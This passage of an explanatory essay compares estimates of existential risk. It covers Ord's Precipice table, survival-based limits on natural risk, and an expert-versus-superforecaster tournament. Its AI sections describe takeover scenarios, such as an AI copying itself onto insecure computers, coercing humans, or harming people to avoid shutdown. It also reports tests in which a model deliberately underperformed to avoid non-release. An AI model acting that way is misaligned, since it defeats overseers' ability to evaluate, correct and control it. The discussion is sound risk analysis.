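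Asteroids support this argument because such rules have worked for them. Romana Kofler, of the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs, describes how they were applied to 2024 YR4, an asteroid discovered in December 2024. By 29 January 2025, astronomers put the chance that it would hit the Earth in 2032 at 1.3%, above the 1% at which the International Asteroid Warning Network must raise an alert. For the first time, the office formally notified every member state. A group of space agencies considered planning a deflection but decided that it was too early. The estimate peaked at 3.1%, and by 24 February further observations had reduced it to 0.004%.

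The asteroid was about 60 metres across. It could have caused severe blast damage up to 80 km away, which would be terrible for a city but would kill far fewer than two billion people. The episode shows that the warning system works for an object of that size. A deflection would be a much harder test of cooperation, since states would have to agree on who launches the mission and who bears the risk if it fails.

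Garcia finds no comparable arrangement for military AI. United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have gone on since 2017 without a binding agreement, and the principles that more than 50 states have endorsed are voluntary. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI by 165 votes to two, but treaty talks proceed by consensus, so a few military powers can hold them up. The foundation's staff similarly write that the world mobilises when the chance of an asteroid strike passes 1% but has no equivalent mechanism for climate tipping points, such as a collapse of the Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation. They consider the risk from tipping points far higher.

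This probably helps explain why asteroids have outlasted more likely dangers. By the 2015 figures, a pandemic was 500 times as likely as an asteroid to reach the infinite threshold. But the usefulness of asteroids to the argument cannot be the whole explanation, since pandemics would also make a strong case for international institutions, and Kofler herself uses COVID-19 to show how much damage a rare event can do.

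Pamlin and Armstrong listed a twelfth danger, future bad global governance, that has no equivalent on the 2026 list. It included a world dictatorship, and they warned that well-meant efforts to reduce the other eleven dangers might help bring about a destructive system of global government.

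## Toby Ord's table of existential risks

In 2015 Pamlin and Armstrong estimated the risk from AI at 0–10%. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave a single figure, 10%, in his book *The Precipice* (2020). The book surveys the ways in which humanity might lose its future, and one table gives his estimate of how likely each is in the next hundred years. He explained the main entries in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that he advises.

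| Danger | Chance of existential catastrophe in 100 years |
|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |
| "Natural" pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
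| All risks together | 1 in 6 |

The natural total equals the figure for supervolcanoes because the other natural entries are too small to change it after rounding. By Ord's estimates, the risk from AI is a thousand times that from all natural risks combined, and it accounts for about ten of the seventeen percentage points of overall risk. Most of the rest comes from engineered pandemics and from human-made dangers not listed in the rows above.

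### What the estimates cover

Ord uses Bostrom's wider definition, so his table covers the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. A collapse of civilisation counts if people never recover from it, and so does a future in which humans survive but permanently lose control of what happens to them.

Ord dates a catastrophe to the point of no return, which may come long before the deaths. For an asteroid, that point might be the last day a deflection mission could launch or a government could start stockpiling food. Warming that became unstoppable this century would belong in the table even if it did its worst damage in the next.

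Ord's estimates also account for how he expects people to respond to the risks. If the world continued to mostly ignore them, he would put the total risk at about 1 in 3, but he expects warnings and near misses to prompt enough action to halve it. Because his figures already include this response, the argument that people will act once AI looks dangerous counts against them only if people respond much better than he expects.

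### How the natural figures are built

For each natural risk, Ord took the chance of the event happening within a century from geologists and astronomers. He combined this with his own judgement of the chance that the event would then end humanity's prospects.

For supereruptions, Ord used a chance of 1 in 200 a century. To get from there to 1 in 10,000, one eruption in 50 has to be existential. With the return period of 15,000 years that Willis and colleagues later adopted, the chance of an eruption is 0.67% a century, and the share becomes

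0.01% ÷ 0.67% ≈ 1.5%

or about one supereruption in 67. The interval that Rougier and colleagues gave for the eruption rate stretches this share from roughly 0.5% to 5%.

It is hard to say whether 1.5% is reasonable. *Extinction of the human species*, a paper that cites Ord, points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment people inhabit and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. As far as anyone can tell, the Toba eruption came nowhere near this. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) reviews the evidence. Some researchers argue that the human population shrank drastically around then, but this remains controversial. Sediments from Lake Malawi show no severe volcanic winter in East Africa, though they average the climate over decades and could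 miss a short one. People in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and most great ape species show no sign of a collapse in numbers.

An eruption could also be existential if it caused civilisation to collapse and never recover. Ord thinks recovery is likely, because civilisation arose independently in at least five parts of the world. He told Wiblin and colleagues that it was still unclear how a supereruption could cause extinction. The 1.5% is best read as an allowance for uncertainty about the aftermath.

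That allowance greatly affects the result. Pamlin and Armstrong used a similar definition and the same horizon, and gave supervolcanoes 0.00003%, about 330 times lower than Ord's figure. Ord's eruption rate is at most 36 times the rate implied by the return periods available to them from the 2004 study, so the remaining factor of at least nine must come from a different judgement of how bad an eruption would be. The two sources agree closely on asteroids, so they rank the two natural hazards in opposite order. Asteroids were four times as dangerous as supervolcanoes in the 2015 estimates and a hundred times less dangerous in Ord's 2020 estimates.

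The asteroid figure is based on better information. In an average century, the chance that an asteroid at least 10 km across hits the Earth is about 1 in 1.5 million. Astronomers know of four that size on orbits near the Earth's, believe they have found them all, and have worked out that none will hit in the next hundred years. Ord therefore puts the risk from them this century at no more than a hundredth of the average, which is under 1% of the figure in his table. The rest must come from comets and smaller asteroids. Astronomers had found about 95% of the asteroids between 1 and 10 km across. Comets of 10 km or more are about as likely to hit as asteroids of that size, but they often travel faster and give much less warning because they come from the outer solar system.

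Deflection would not help much with objects this large. A 10 km asteroid has a thousand times the mass of a 1 km one, and Ord was surprised to learn that none of the proposed deflection methods would work on it. The estimate is low because such impacts are rare and astronomers have searched for asteroids of this size.

### What 200,000 years of survival can show

Adding up known hazards leaves out undiscovered ones. Scientists did not confirm that impacts make craters until 1960, or propose that an impact had killed the dinosaurs until 1980, so the list may well be incomplete. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues avoid this problem by asking how high the total natural risk could be, given that humans are still here.

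Suppose that the chance of extinction in any year is a small constant, μ. The chance of surviving t years is then (1 − μ)^t, which is very nearly e^(−μt). The oldest fossils of anatomically modern humans from Ethiopia are about 200,000 years old. To find the rate at which humans would have had only a 10% chance of lasting that long, set e^(−200,000μ) equal to 0.1 and take logarithms:

μ = ln(10) ÷ 200,000 = 2.303 ÷ 200,000 ≈ 0.0000115

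This is about 1 in 87,000 a year. If the true rate were higher, humanity's chance of surviving this long would have been less than one in ten. For a survival chance of one in a million, the logarithm is 13.8 instead of 2.303, and the rate is about 1 in 14,000 a year. A rate above that is very hard to believe.

The limit is tighter if the record starts earlier. The last column gives the rate at a 10% chance of survival as a risk per century, for comparison with Ord's table.

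| Start of the record | Years survived | Annual rate at 10% chance of survival | Annual rate at one-in-a-million chance | 10% rate per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils, Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 870 |
| Modern human fossils, Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 1,400 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 | 1 in 2,600 |
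| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 8,700 |

These figures give the probability that humanity would have survived this long at a given extinction rate. A 10% chance of survival at a rate of 1 in 87,000 does not mean a 10% probability that the rate is higher than that, which also depends on what a person believed beforehand. Someone who initially considered that rate and a negligible one equally likely should end up giving the higher rate a probability of about 9%.

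The risk could also have varied over time, since the same calculation limits its average over the whole period. But the argument does require that natural risk is no higher now than it used to be, and for most hazards it is probably lower. Humans lived only in Africa for about 130,000 of the past 200,000 years, so a disaster on one continent could have threatened all of them. They now live on every continent and grow many kinds of crops.

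Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 a century for all natural risks is well below the 1 in 870 that human survival since the time of the Ethiopian fossils supports. Only the survival record of the whole genus supports a figure close to his, and that record includes species that died out. His estimate therefore needs other evidence, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues supply some. Their highest estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 5,600 a century for a typical species, and another estimate from fossils gives 1 in 25,000. Humans are probably safer than a typical mammal because they are numerous, widespread and able to eat almost anything. Mass extinctions have happened about once in 30 million years. This evidence makes 1 in 10,000 plausible, but it does not establish the risk to within a factor of ten.

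Supereruptions happen about once in 17,000 years, which is about five times as often as the extinction limit of 1 in 87,000. The two rates are compatible if at most one supereruption in five could wipe out humanity, and Ord's 1.5% is well below that. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues write that the rate of supereruptions exceeds even the limit of 1 in 14,000, but it is slightly lower. If one happens every 15,000 years, humans have lived through roughly 13, and at a 1.5% risk of extinction each, they had an 82% chance of surviving them all. Their survival is therefore not enough to distinguish 1.5% from a much smaller share.

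### Whether survivors can trust their own record

One objection to inferring safety from survival is that any species able to study its past will find an unbroken record of survival, however dangerous its world is. If there were thousands of inhabited planets and most suffered extinction, the people on the few that escaped would still look back on a long, peaceful history and conclude that the risk was small.

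Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that the length of the record is still informative about the extinction rate. They add a second random event to the model, the step at which a species becomes able to study its own history. If this step takes a million years on average but extinction typically comes after a thousand, nearly every such species dies out before it can do any science. The rare exceptions must have taken the step unusually early, after about a thousand years, so their records would be short. A record of 200,000 years would therefore be evidence against such a high extinction rate.

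In the simplest version, the step is equally likely to happen in any year. The correction is then small, however slow the step is. At worst, the limit of 1 in 87,000 loosens to about 1 in 53,000, and the limit of 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000.

The reply fails if science takes a fixed amount of time to develop. If no species could develop it in less than 200,000 years, every scientist would find that their species had survived at least that long, and the record would lose most of its value as evidence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, a species would have a chance of e^(−20), or about 1 in 500 million, of lasting 200,000 years (the paper gives 1 in 200 million). This explanation of the human record works only if an early arrival of science was even less likely than that. They also cite archaeological evidence that the timing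 of at least some steps towards science varied a great deal. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

In intermediate cases, science needs many steps in sequence. The model needs about 16 slow steps to make a 200,000-year record unremarkable at an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000. With that many steps, the chance of science arising within 10,000 years is less than one in a trillion. Few people would defend such confidence, but a milder version with a handful of necessary steps is easy to believe, and it would weaken the limits somewhat.

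Koehler raised a version of this objection with Ord, asking whether humans with a much shorter history would have been clever enough to ask the question. Ord conceded that there were complications and that some theories of how to reason about one's own existence would cause problems for parts of the book. The other evidence in the 2019 paper is therefore important. The fossil record of other mammals is much less exposed to this bias, because whether an extinct antelope species lasted one million years or two made little difference to whether humans would evolve to study it.

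### Why survival sets no useful limit on AI risk

The argument works only for dangers that humans have faced for a long time. In Ord's rougher version, the risk per century is probably below one divided by the number of centuries survived. For *Homo sapiens* the limit is 1 in 2,000. For a civilisation with cities and writing, which is about 50 centuries old, it is 2%, and for the roughly two centuries since the Industrial Revolution it is 50%. For AI more capable than humans, the number of centuries is zero, so the method sets no limit.

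Ord leaves pandemics out of his natural total because farming, cities and air travel have changed how diseases start and how far they spread, so humanity's survival in the distant past is weaker evidence about them. Medicine and quarantine reduce the danger, and he judges that the risk from a natural pandemic is roughly the same as before. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that natural disease could have a chance above 1 in 1,000 of causing extinction each year only if modern conditions had made it at least 14 times as dangerous as all natural risks combined once were.

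Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that being unable to set a limit on a risk does not make it high, so the claim that human-made risks exceed natural ones needs separate evidence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis, during which President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If a nuclear war had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction, the extinction risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their highest limit for natural risk.

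The example is weaker than it looks, because it compares the worst year of the Cold War with an average over 200,000 years. Spread over the 75 years from 1945 to 2020, one such crisis comes to about 1 in 225,000 a year. That is below the 1 in 87,000 limit on natural risk, but more than four times Ord's estimate of natural risk, about 1 in a million a year. The figure of one nuclear war in a thousand causing human extinction is also an assumption. In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that there was no known scientific pathway from an all-out war with current arsenals to human extinction.

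The general conclusion can hold without this example because the gap in Ord's table is so wide. His total for all risks is more than 1,600 times his total for natural ones. Even if he overestimated every human-made risk a hundredfold, together they would still be well above asteroids and supervolcanoes combined. To reverse the order, a reader would have to be confident that AI, engineered diseases and the other human-made risks together carry a risk below 1 in 10,000 a century.

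### Ord's case for 1 in 10

Ord reached the AI figure by multiplying two judgements: a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity within a hundred years, and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future.

Ord based the 50% on his own knowledge of the field and on surveys in which typical AI experts gave about the same answer. Members of the public also gave about that answer in surveys, but this adds little because most people have no special information about the matter. He thought anyone with a very different number should explain why.

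The argument for the 20% starts by comparing species. Humans decide what happens to orangutans, and not the reverse, because humans are better at thinking, communicating and working together. An AI system that surpassed people in these abilities could take over the position humans now hold. Ord thinks it would not need robots. Stalin and Hitler were each one person, yet they gained control of a large share of the world's military power through other people. An AI system could copy itself onto millions of insecure computers and then pay, threaten or persuade humans to act for it. Unlike a virus, it would also be pursuing a goal, so it could deliberately try to reach the last survivors in remote places.

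Ord thought that a badly misaligned system might well use the world for its own ends but keep humans alive, perhaps because they would be the most interesting thing within its reach. His 10% therefore includes outcomes in which humans survive, whereas the 5% in the 2008 survey covered only extinction.

Ord's evidence for a 20% chance that control would fail was that the people trying to align AI with human values were finding it extremely difficult and were not very hopeful. They know the problem best, but many of them chose it because they already thought it was hard, so the 20% is less well supported than his other number.

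### Objections to the AI figure

Ord starts from what seems realistic, which for losing control of machines more intelligent than us is somewhere between 5% and 95%, and he sees no reason to begin near zero. Many scientists would start from a very low probability for such an extraordinary event and ask anyone who thinks it more likely to prove it. Ord thinks this habit may help keep false claims out of science but is a poor way to estimate a risk. He grants that when there is little evidence, people with different starting points will not be driven to the same answer. A well-informed person can therefore reject his figure without making a mistake.

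Wiblin defended the estimate by arguing that it is a strong claim to be 95% confident that an immensely powerful technology will be safe when nobody yet knows how it will work. Koehler answered that Ord's position also seems like a strong claim, since it gives a one-in-five chance to a disaster that almost nobody wants and that people would bring on themselves. If the danger were obvious, Koehler said, surely no one would switch the system on. Ord replied that states built nuclear arsenals knowing full well what the weapons could do. He also expected the danger to remain debatable. Some developers would put it at 50% and others at 2%, and those with the lowest estimates would be the most willing to go ahead.

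Koehler also noticed that dangers with less precedent rank higher in the table. Ord agreed that the two are connected, because people can conclude that a risk is low only when they have a long record to draw on. AI's place at the top therefore partly reflects ignorance. Ord accepted that a little new evidence could change his largest figures the most.

*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, an online commentary that admires Ord's book, quotes his warnings that the figures are neither objective nor precise, but adds that people may anchor on them anyway. Ord considered leaving the numbers out but decided this would be almost irresponsible, because a phrase such as "serious risk" could mean one in a million or one in ten.

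Ord also thinks the exact number matters less than critics suppose. He told Wiblin and colleagues that if someone put the AI risk at 2%, it would take little evidence to close the gap between their estimates, and the sensible response would be much the same. He makes a similar point in the book about a sceptic who says 1 in 100. This is a convincing argument that AI deserves serious attention, but it does not support AI's place at the top of his table, because at 2% AI would fall below engineered pandemics, which he puts at 1 in 30.

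### Revisions since 2020

Ord returned to the four largest risks in the 2024 talk. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because emissions were following a lower path than the worst projections and scientists had narrowed the range of warming they expected from a doubling of carbon dioxide. He thought nuclear risk had risen after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the last major arms treaty between the United States and Russia was due to expire. He saw some changes that raised the risks from pandemics and AI and others that lowered them. He gave no new numbers, explaining that he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none of the risks had changed by that much. The talk did not cover asteroids or supervolcanoes.

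Ord thought the shift in AI from game-playing systems, which learned to win by any available means, to language models had mixed effects. Language models learn from human writing, which contains a great deal about what people value, and they are not inherently agents that pursue goals. He thought their abilities might level off near those of the people whose text they imitate. But language models need so much computing power that the laboratories, once fairly academic and cautious, had come to depend on large companies that wanted products quickly. He welcomed new interest from governments but worried about the race between the largest technology companies, which he thought understood the dangers less well than the specialised laboratories.

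Two of the reassuring points soon looked weaker. In *Will AI Destroy Humanity? (2025)*, a podcast interview, Ord said developers had gone back to training models by reward, which pushed the models past human level on some mathematical and programming tasks and made them behave more like agents again. He described tests in which a model deliberately did badly after learning that it would not be released if it performed too well. *The Precipice* had called the case for AI risk the most speculative of any major risk in the book. By late 2025 he considered it less speculative, though he still thought progress might stall or alignment might prove easier than he feared.

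In an interview with Wiblin recorded on 2 July 2026, Ord doubted that self-improving AI would cause an intelligence explosion, but thought it credible enough to favour a moratorium on superintelligence. His median date for AI capable of taking over the world and of at least doubling the pace of science was 2038.

That date fits poorly with the table's estimate of 1 in 10 for AI. In 2020 he gave AI more intelligent than humanity a 50% chance of arriving within a century, and in 2026 he gave a similarly powerful kind of AI the same chance of arriving by about 2038. If the chance of losing control were still 20%, the possibility of arrival by 2038 would alone contribute a risk of 10%, and the risk for the whole century would approach 20% if eventual arrival were nearly certain. This calculation combines answers he gave separately, and it fails if he has become more hopeful about alignment. Even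 a doubling from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5 would be too small to show on a scale that moves in factors of ten.

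## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Ord's figures were one person's judgement. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute gave a similar task to 169 people in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants could win money for predicting well and for persuading one another. Eighty were experts and 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions. The organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would bring the two groups to similar numbers, but after four months their forecasts on AI were still far apart.

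### How the tournament worked

The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, came from the research team of Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered the study of superforecasters. It listed AI, biosecurity, climate and nuclear war as the main subjects. Most of the experts came from these fields, including about 30 from AI, and roughly 15 more studied existential risk in general. The tournament had no separate group of asteroid or volcano specialists.

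The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. Later they joined teams, argued in writing and revised their forecasts. Each team also summarized its best arguments, including those for forecasts above and below its median.

The Institute could score forecasts for dates up to 2030 against what happened. That doesn't work for extinction by 2100, because nobody would be alive to collect a prize for predicting it, and few people would wait that long to be paid for predicting survival. For later dates the Institute used reciprocal scoring, which *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock, 2022) recommended for questions that are hard to score objectively. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and they scored higher the closer those predictions were. The method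 rewards people for understanding views they don't share, but it cannot detect an error that everyone makes. The Institute also offered prizes for well-argued reasons.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The blogger Scott Alexander notes in *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) that even the Black Death might not qualify, because it killed people over decades. The tournament defined extinction as a world population below 5,000, a much narrower category than Ord's existential catastrophe.

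### The medians for 2100

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists the superforecasters' medians for each danger and the AI experts' medians for AI. The Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the experts' medians for all causes, and a reader's comment below it gives the experts' figure for nuclear extinction. A Lancet commission reused some of the tournament's figures in 2026.

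| Danger | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | – | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | – | 0.01% | – |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | – | 0.0018% | – |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | – | 0.0043% | – |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

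The superforecasters' top danger depended on how severe the catastrophe was. They thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

Both groups thought an AI catastrophe could stop short of extinction, whereas the equal medians in the 2008 Oxford survey had suggested that any AI catastrophe would cause extinction. The median probability of extinction from AI was 18% of the median for catastrophe among superforecasters and 25% among AI experts. For nuclear weapons, the superforecasters' extinction median was about 2% of their catastrophe median.

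The pathogen figures deserve less weight than the others. The Institute's funders worried that a long discussion of engineered diseases could spread dangerous information, so the organisers kept the subject out of the main tournament. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, they instead asked about it in separate surveys at the beginning and end, without debate. The table uses the later answers. The superforecasters' 0.01% for extinction from engineered pathogens is less than one three-hundredth of Ord's 1 in 30 for existential catastrophe.

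### Asteroids and volcanoes in a single question

The tournament had no separate question about asteroids or supervolcanoes. It grouped them with comets and other natural causes, excluding natural disease, so its results, unlike those of the 2015 report and Ord, cannot be used to rank the two hazards against each other.

The geological record gives a rough check on the combined figure. With a return period of 15,000 years, the chance of a supereruption in the 78 years from 2023 to 2100 is about 0.52%. A large asteroid impact is so much rarer that eruptions should account for most of the total. The superforecasters' 0.05% for a catastrophe then implies that at most about one supereruption in ten would kill a tenth of humanity:

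0.05% ÷ 0.52% ≈ 9.6%

That seems low, because the tournament's threshold falls within Willis and colleagues' tentative range for the possible death toll. If half of all supereruptions crossed the threshold, the chance of a natural catastrophe would be at least 0.26%, five times the superforecasters' median.

An extinction probability of 0.0043% implies that at most about one in 120 supereruptions would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. Ord's estimate implies about one in 67, assuming the same return period. The difference is small for a judgement that nobody can check against past cases, and Ord's wider definition could explain it.

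### AI risk divided by natural risk

The superforecasters' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is about 43 times their median for a natural one, again excluding disease, and the ratio for extinction is 88. If the true chance of a natural catastrophe were 0.26%, the first ratio would fall to about 8 without any change in the AI forecast.

The superforecasters ranked AI, nuclear and natural risk in the same order as Ord, but with AI much less far ahead. Ord put AI at 100 times nuclear war and 1,000 times all natural risks, whereas the superforecasters' median extinction estimates put it at 5 times nuclear weapons and 88 times natural causes. Hadshar, who gives these figures, writes that the superforecasters agreed with Ord on the ratios between the three risks and disagreed only on their absolute size, which is inconsistent with the figures.

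The order of the two risks also depends on the period. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2030 was 0.0004% from natural causes and 0.0001% from AI. By 2050, the probability was higher for AI, at 0.03% against 0.0014% for natural causes. The next table shows each median divided by the number of years it covers, counting from the start of 2023.

| Extinction by | Natural causes, average per year | AI, average per year |
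|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.00005% | 0.00001% |
| 2050 | 0.00005% | 0.001% |
| 2100 | 0.00006% | 0.005% |

The figures for natural risks rise almost exactly as they would if the annual risk were constant, which is how geologists treat the risk of eruptions. The AI figures rise about 400-fold because the superforecasters expected nearly all the danger to come from systems that did not yet exist. A ratio of AI risk to natural risk is therefore of little use unless it specifies a date.

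The AI experts' ratio is harder to calculate because Hadshar's table gives no expert median for natural causes, but it can be estimated from the individual answers. Among all experts and superforecasters who gave a probability above zero, the median chance of natural extinction was equivalent to about 0.005% by 2100. The AI experts' 3% is 600 times as high. This estimate is rough because the 0.005% combines both groups' answers, but it would be wrong by a large factor only if the AI experts held very unusual views about natural hazards. For all participants together, the median for AI extinction was about 1%, which makes the ratio 200.

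Even that substitute is unavailable for catastrophe. If the AI experts shared the superforecasters' estimate of 0.05% for natural hazards, their 12% estimate for AI would be 240 times as high.

### Where the groups disagreed

The AI experts' median forecast was 5.6 times the superforecasters' for a catastrophe caused by AI and 7.9 times for extinction. One might expect the two groups to differ less on natural hazards, since both could base their estimates on the same evidence from craters and ash layers.

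The medians for all participants give indirect evidence of how much the experts and superforecasters disagreed. If the experts as a group gave much higher probabilities than the superforecasters, the overall median should be well above the superforecasters' median. It is 2.6 times as high for AI extinction but only about 1.2 times as high for natural extinction, and some of the latter difference comes from leaving out answers of zero. The experts' typical estimate for natural extinction was therefore probably close to the superforecasters', and the two groups differed less over natural extinction than over AI extinction.

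This test could miss a small group of specialists with unusual views. For nuclear extinction the factor is only 1.35, although the experts' median in the table is more than seven times the superforecasters'. A panel of volcanologists might have answered the questions about eruptions quite differently from the experts who took part.

The Institute reported that the groups were furthest apart on AI and most similar on nuclear war. It measured the gaps between their estimates in percentage points, and such gaps are always small when both estimates are small. Measured as a ratio, the gap on nuclear extinction was almost as large as the gap on AI extinction.

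### How far individuals differed

The differences within each group were much larger than the difference between the groups' medians. The highest superforecaster estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. Even without zeros and the most extreme 5% at each end, participants' estimates ranged from about 1 in a million to 37%. With the same exclusions, estimates for extinction from natural causes ranged from about 1 in 6.6 million to 1%.

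The top of the range for natural extinction is hard to defend. A 1% chance of extinction is about twice the chance of a supereruption, and most people would expect humanity to survive one. At least one participant gave a figure of about 50%. Nine of the 159 people who answered, six of them superforecasters, gave natural extinction a probability of exactly zero. They presumably meant "negligible", since large asteroids exist. For extinction from AI, 7 of 163 answered zero.

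Because the answers vary so widely, the choice of average matters a great deal. When each forecast is converted to an annual risk, the arithmetic mean for natural extinction is 179 times the geometric mean, which is much less sensitive to a few very high answers. For AI, the ratio is 22. Using the arithmetic mean for natural extinction would therefore have produced a much larger number than the median of 0.0043%.

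The wording of a question can matter even more. In a related survey of college graduates, the Institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% among people who answered as a percentage, and 1 in 30 million among those who answered as odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events. An Institute employee, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, thought that experts with settled views and superforecasters used to probabilities would be less affected by the wording. That is plausible, but the effect on the graduates was more than a million-fold, and even a much smaller one could change the tournament's medians.

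### The arguments about AI

Hadshar summarised the reasons teams gave for their forecasts. Teams disagreed, for example, about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time. Doubters pointed out that predictions of advanced AI had a poor record and that the gains from building larger systems might run out. Others answered that recent progress was impressive and faster than forecasters had expected.

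Participants also disagreed about how an AI system could kill nearly everyone. The more worried participants suggested engineered diseases, nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains and technologies that AI might invent, and argued that one successful attempt would be enough. Sceptics thought the logistics would be extremely difficult. They argued that millions of people live in remote places, that an AI system would gain little from the effort of reaching them, and that humans would defend themselves, perhaps with the help of other AI systems. This argument applies most strongly to extinction as the tournament strictly defined it, and much less to a catastrophe that kills one person in ten.

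Sceptics said that AI systems would have no ill will towards people and might look for resources in space. Their opponents thought a system could harm people without ill will, either to stop them from switching it off or by using up resources they need while pursuing some other goal. The two sides also disagreed about whether people would let AI run critical systems. Some expected caution and regulation to prevent it, while others thought the efficiency gains would be too tempting.

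After the tournament, the Institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered, the median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. Among just over 20 AI experts, it rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was still six times as high, so most of the disagreement was not about when AGI would arrive. The medians for extinction by 2200 were closer, at 3% and 7%, so some superforecasters evidently expected a serious danger from AI, but after 2100.

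The disagreement had less effect on how participants would spend money. Both groups gave AI the largest share when asked to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among dangers. The Institute also asked them to divide $50 billion in an imagined world that was spending nothing on these dangers. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave the largest share of that sum to nuclear risk. They probably favored AI for the extra resources because, as Hadshar suggests, they considered it underfunded relative to what others already spent.

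### Why argument changed few minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views, even though participants had a financial reason to share their best arguments. This would be puzzling if participants were weighing new evidence impartially. Karger and colleagues think participants were more likely looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions where they would not soon be proved wrong.

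In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. These participants also overestimated how high other people's long-range AI forecasts would be. However, someone who sincerely expected little to happen for decades and then a disaster would produce the same pattern of forecasts. Misjudging other people's opinions also doesn't show that a person is wrong about AI.

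Participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates. The median estimate for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters (16 people) and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts (only five people). Hadshar warns against reading too much into this. Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts but no better at predicting experts' forecasts. They are a fairly small community whose members had often discussed forecasts together, which could explain their advantage even if they have no special insight into the future.

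The format also made persuasion difficult. Commenting on the announcement, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast, then waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting much of the reasoning in the meantime. Teammates were mostly anonymous and communicated in written comments, and another participant had wanted calls to explore disagreements properly. A reader noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

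Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, gave a similar account, which Alexander quotes. McCluskey wanted to focus on how suddenly AI might become dangerous, but the organisers spread the discussion over 59 questions and asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 assigned to them. He met many superforecasters who thought recent AI progress was just another round of hype, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He saw only part of the tournament, but if his experience was typical, some of the AI experts may have had little technical knowledge to offer the sceptics.

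The experts were not a random sample of their professions either. About 42% said they had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement, so this may have raised the experts' estimates, though it could also mean that the people who had thought hardest about the subject were the ones who volunteered.

### What the first results showed

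ChatGPT was released a month after the tournament closed, and the more capable GPT-4 followed in March 2023. That May, the Institute asked a few participants whether they wanted to revise their forecasts. Alexander reports that most did not.

The Forecasting Research Institute counts 172 questions in the tournament, and the outcomes of 38 are now known. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these outcomes with the forecasts. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to the actual results on three standard tests of language models and on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

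| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

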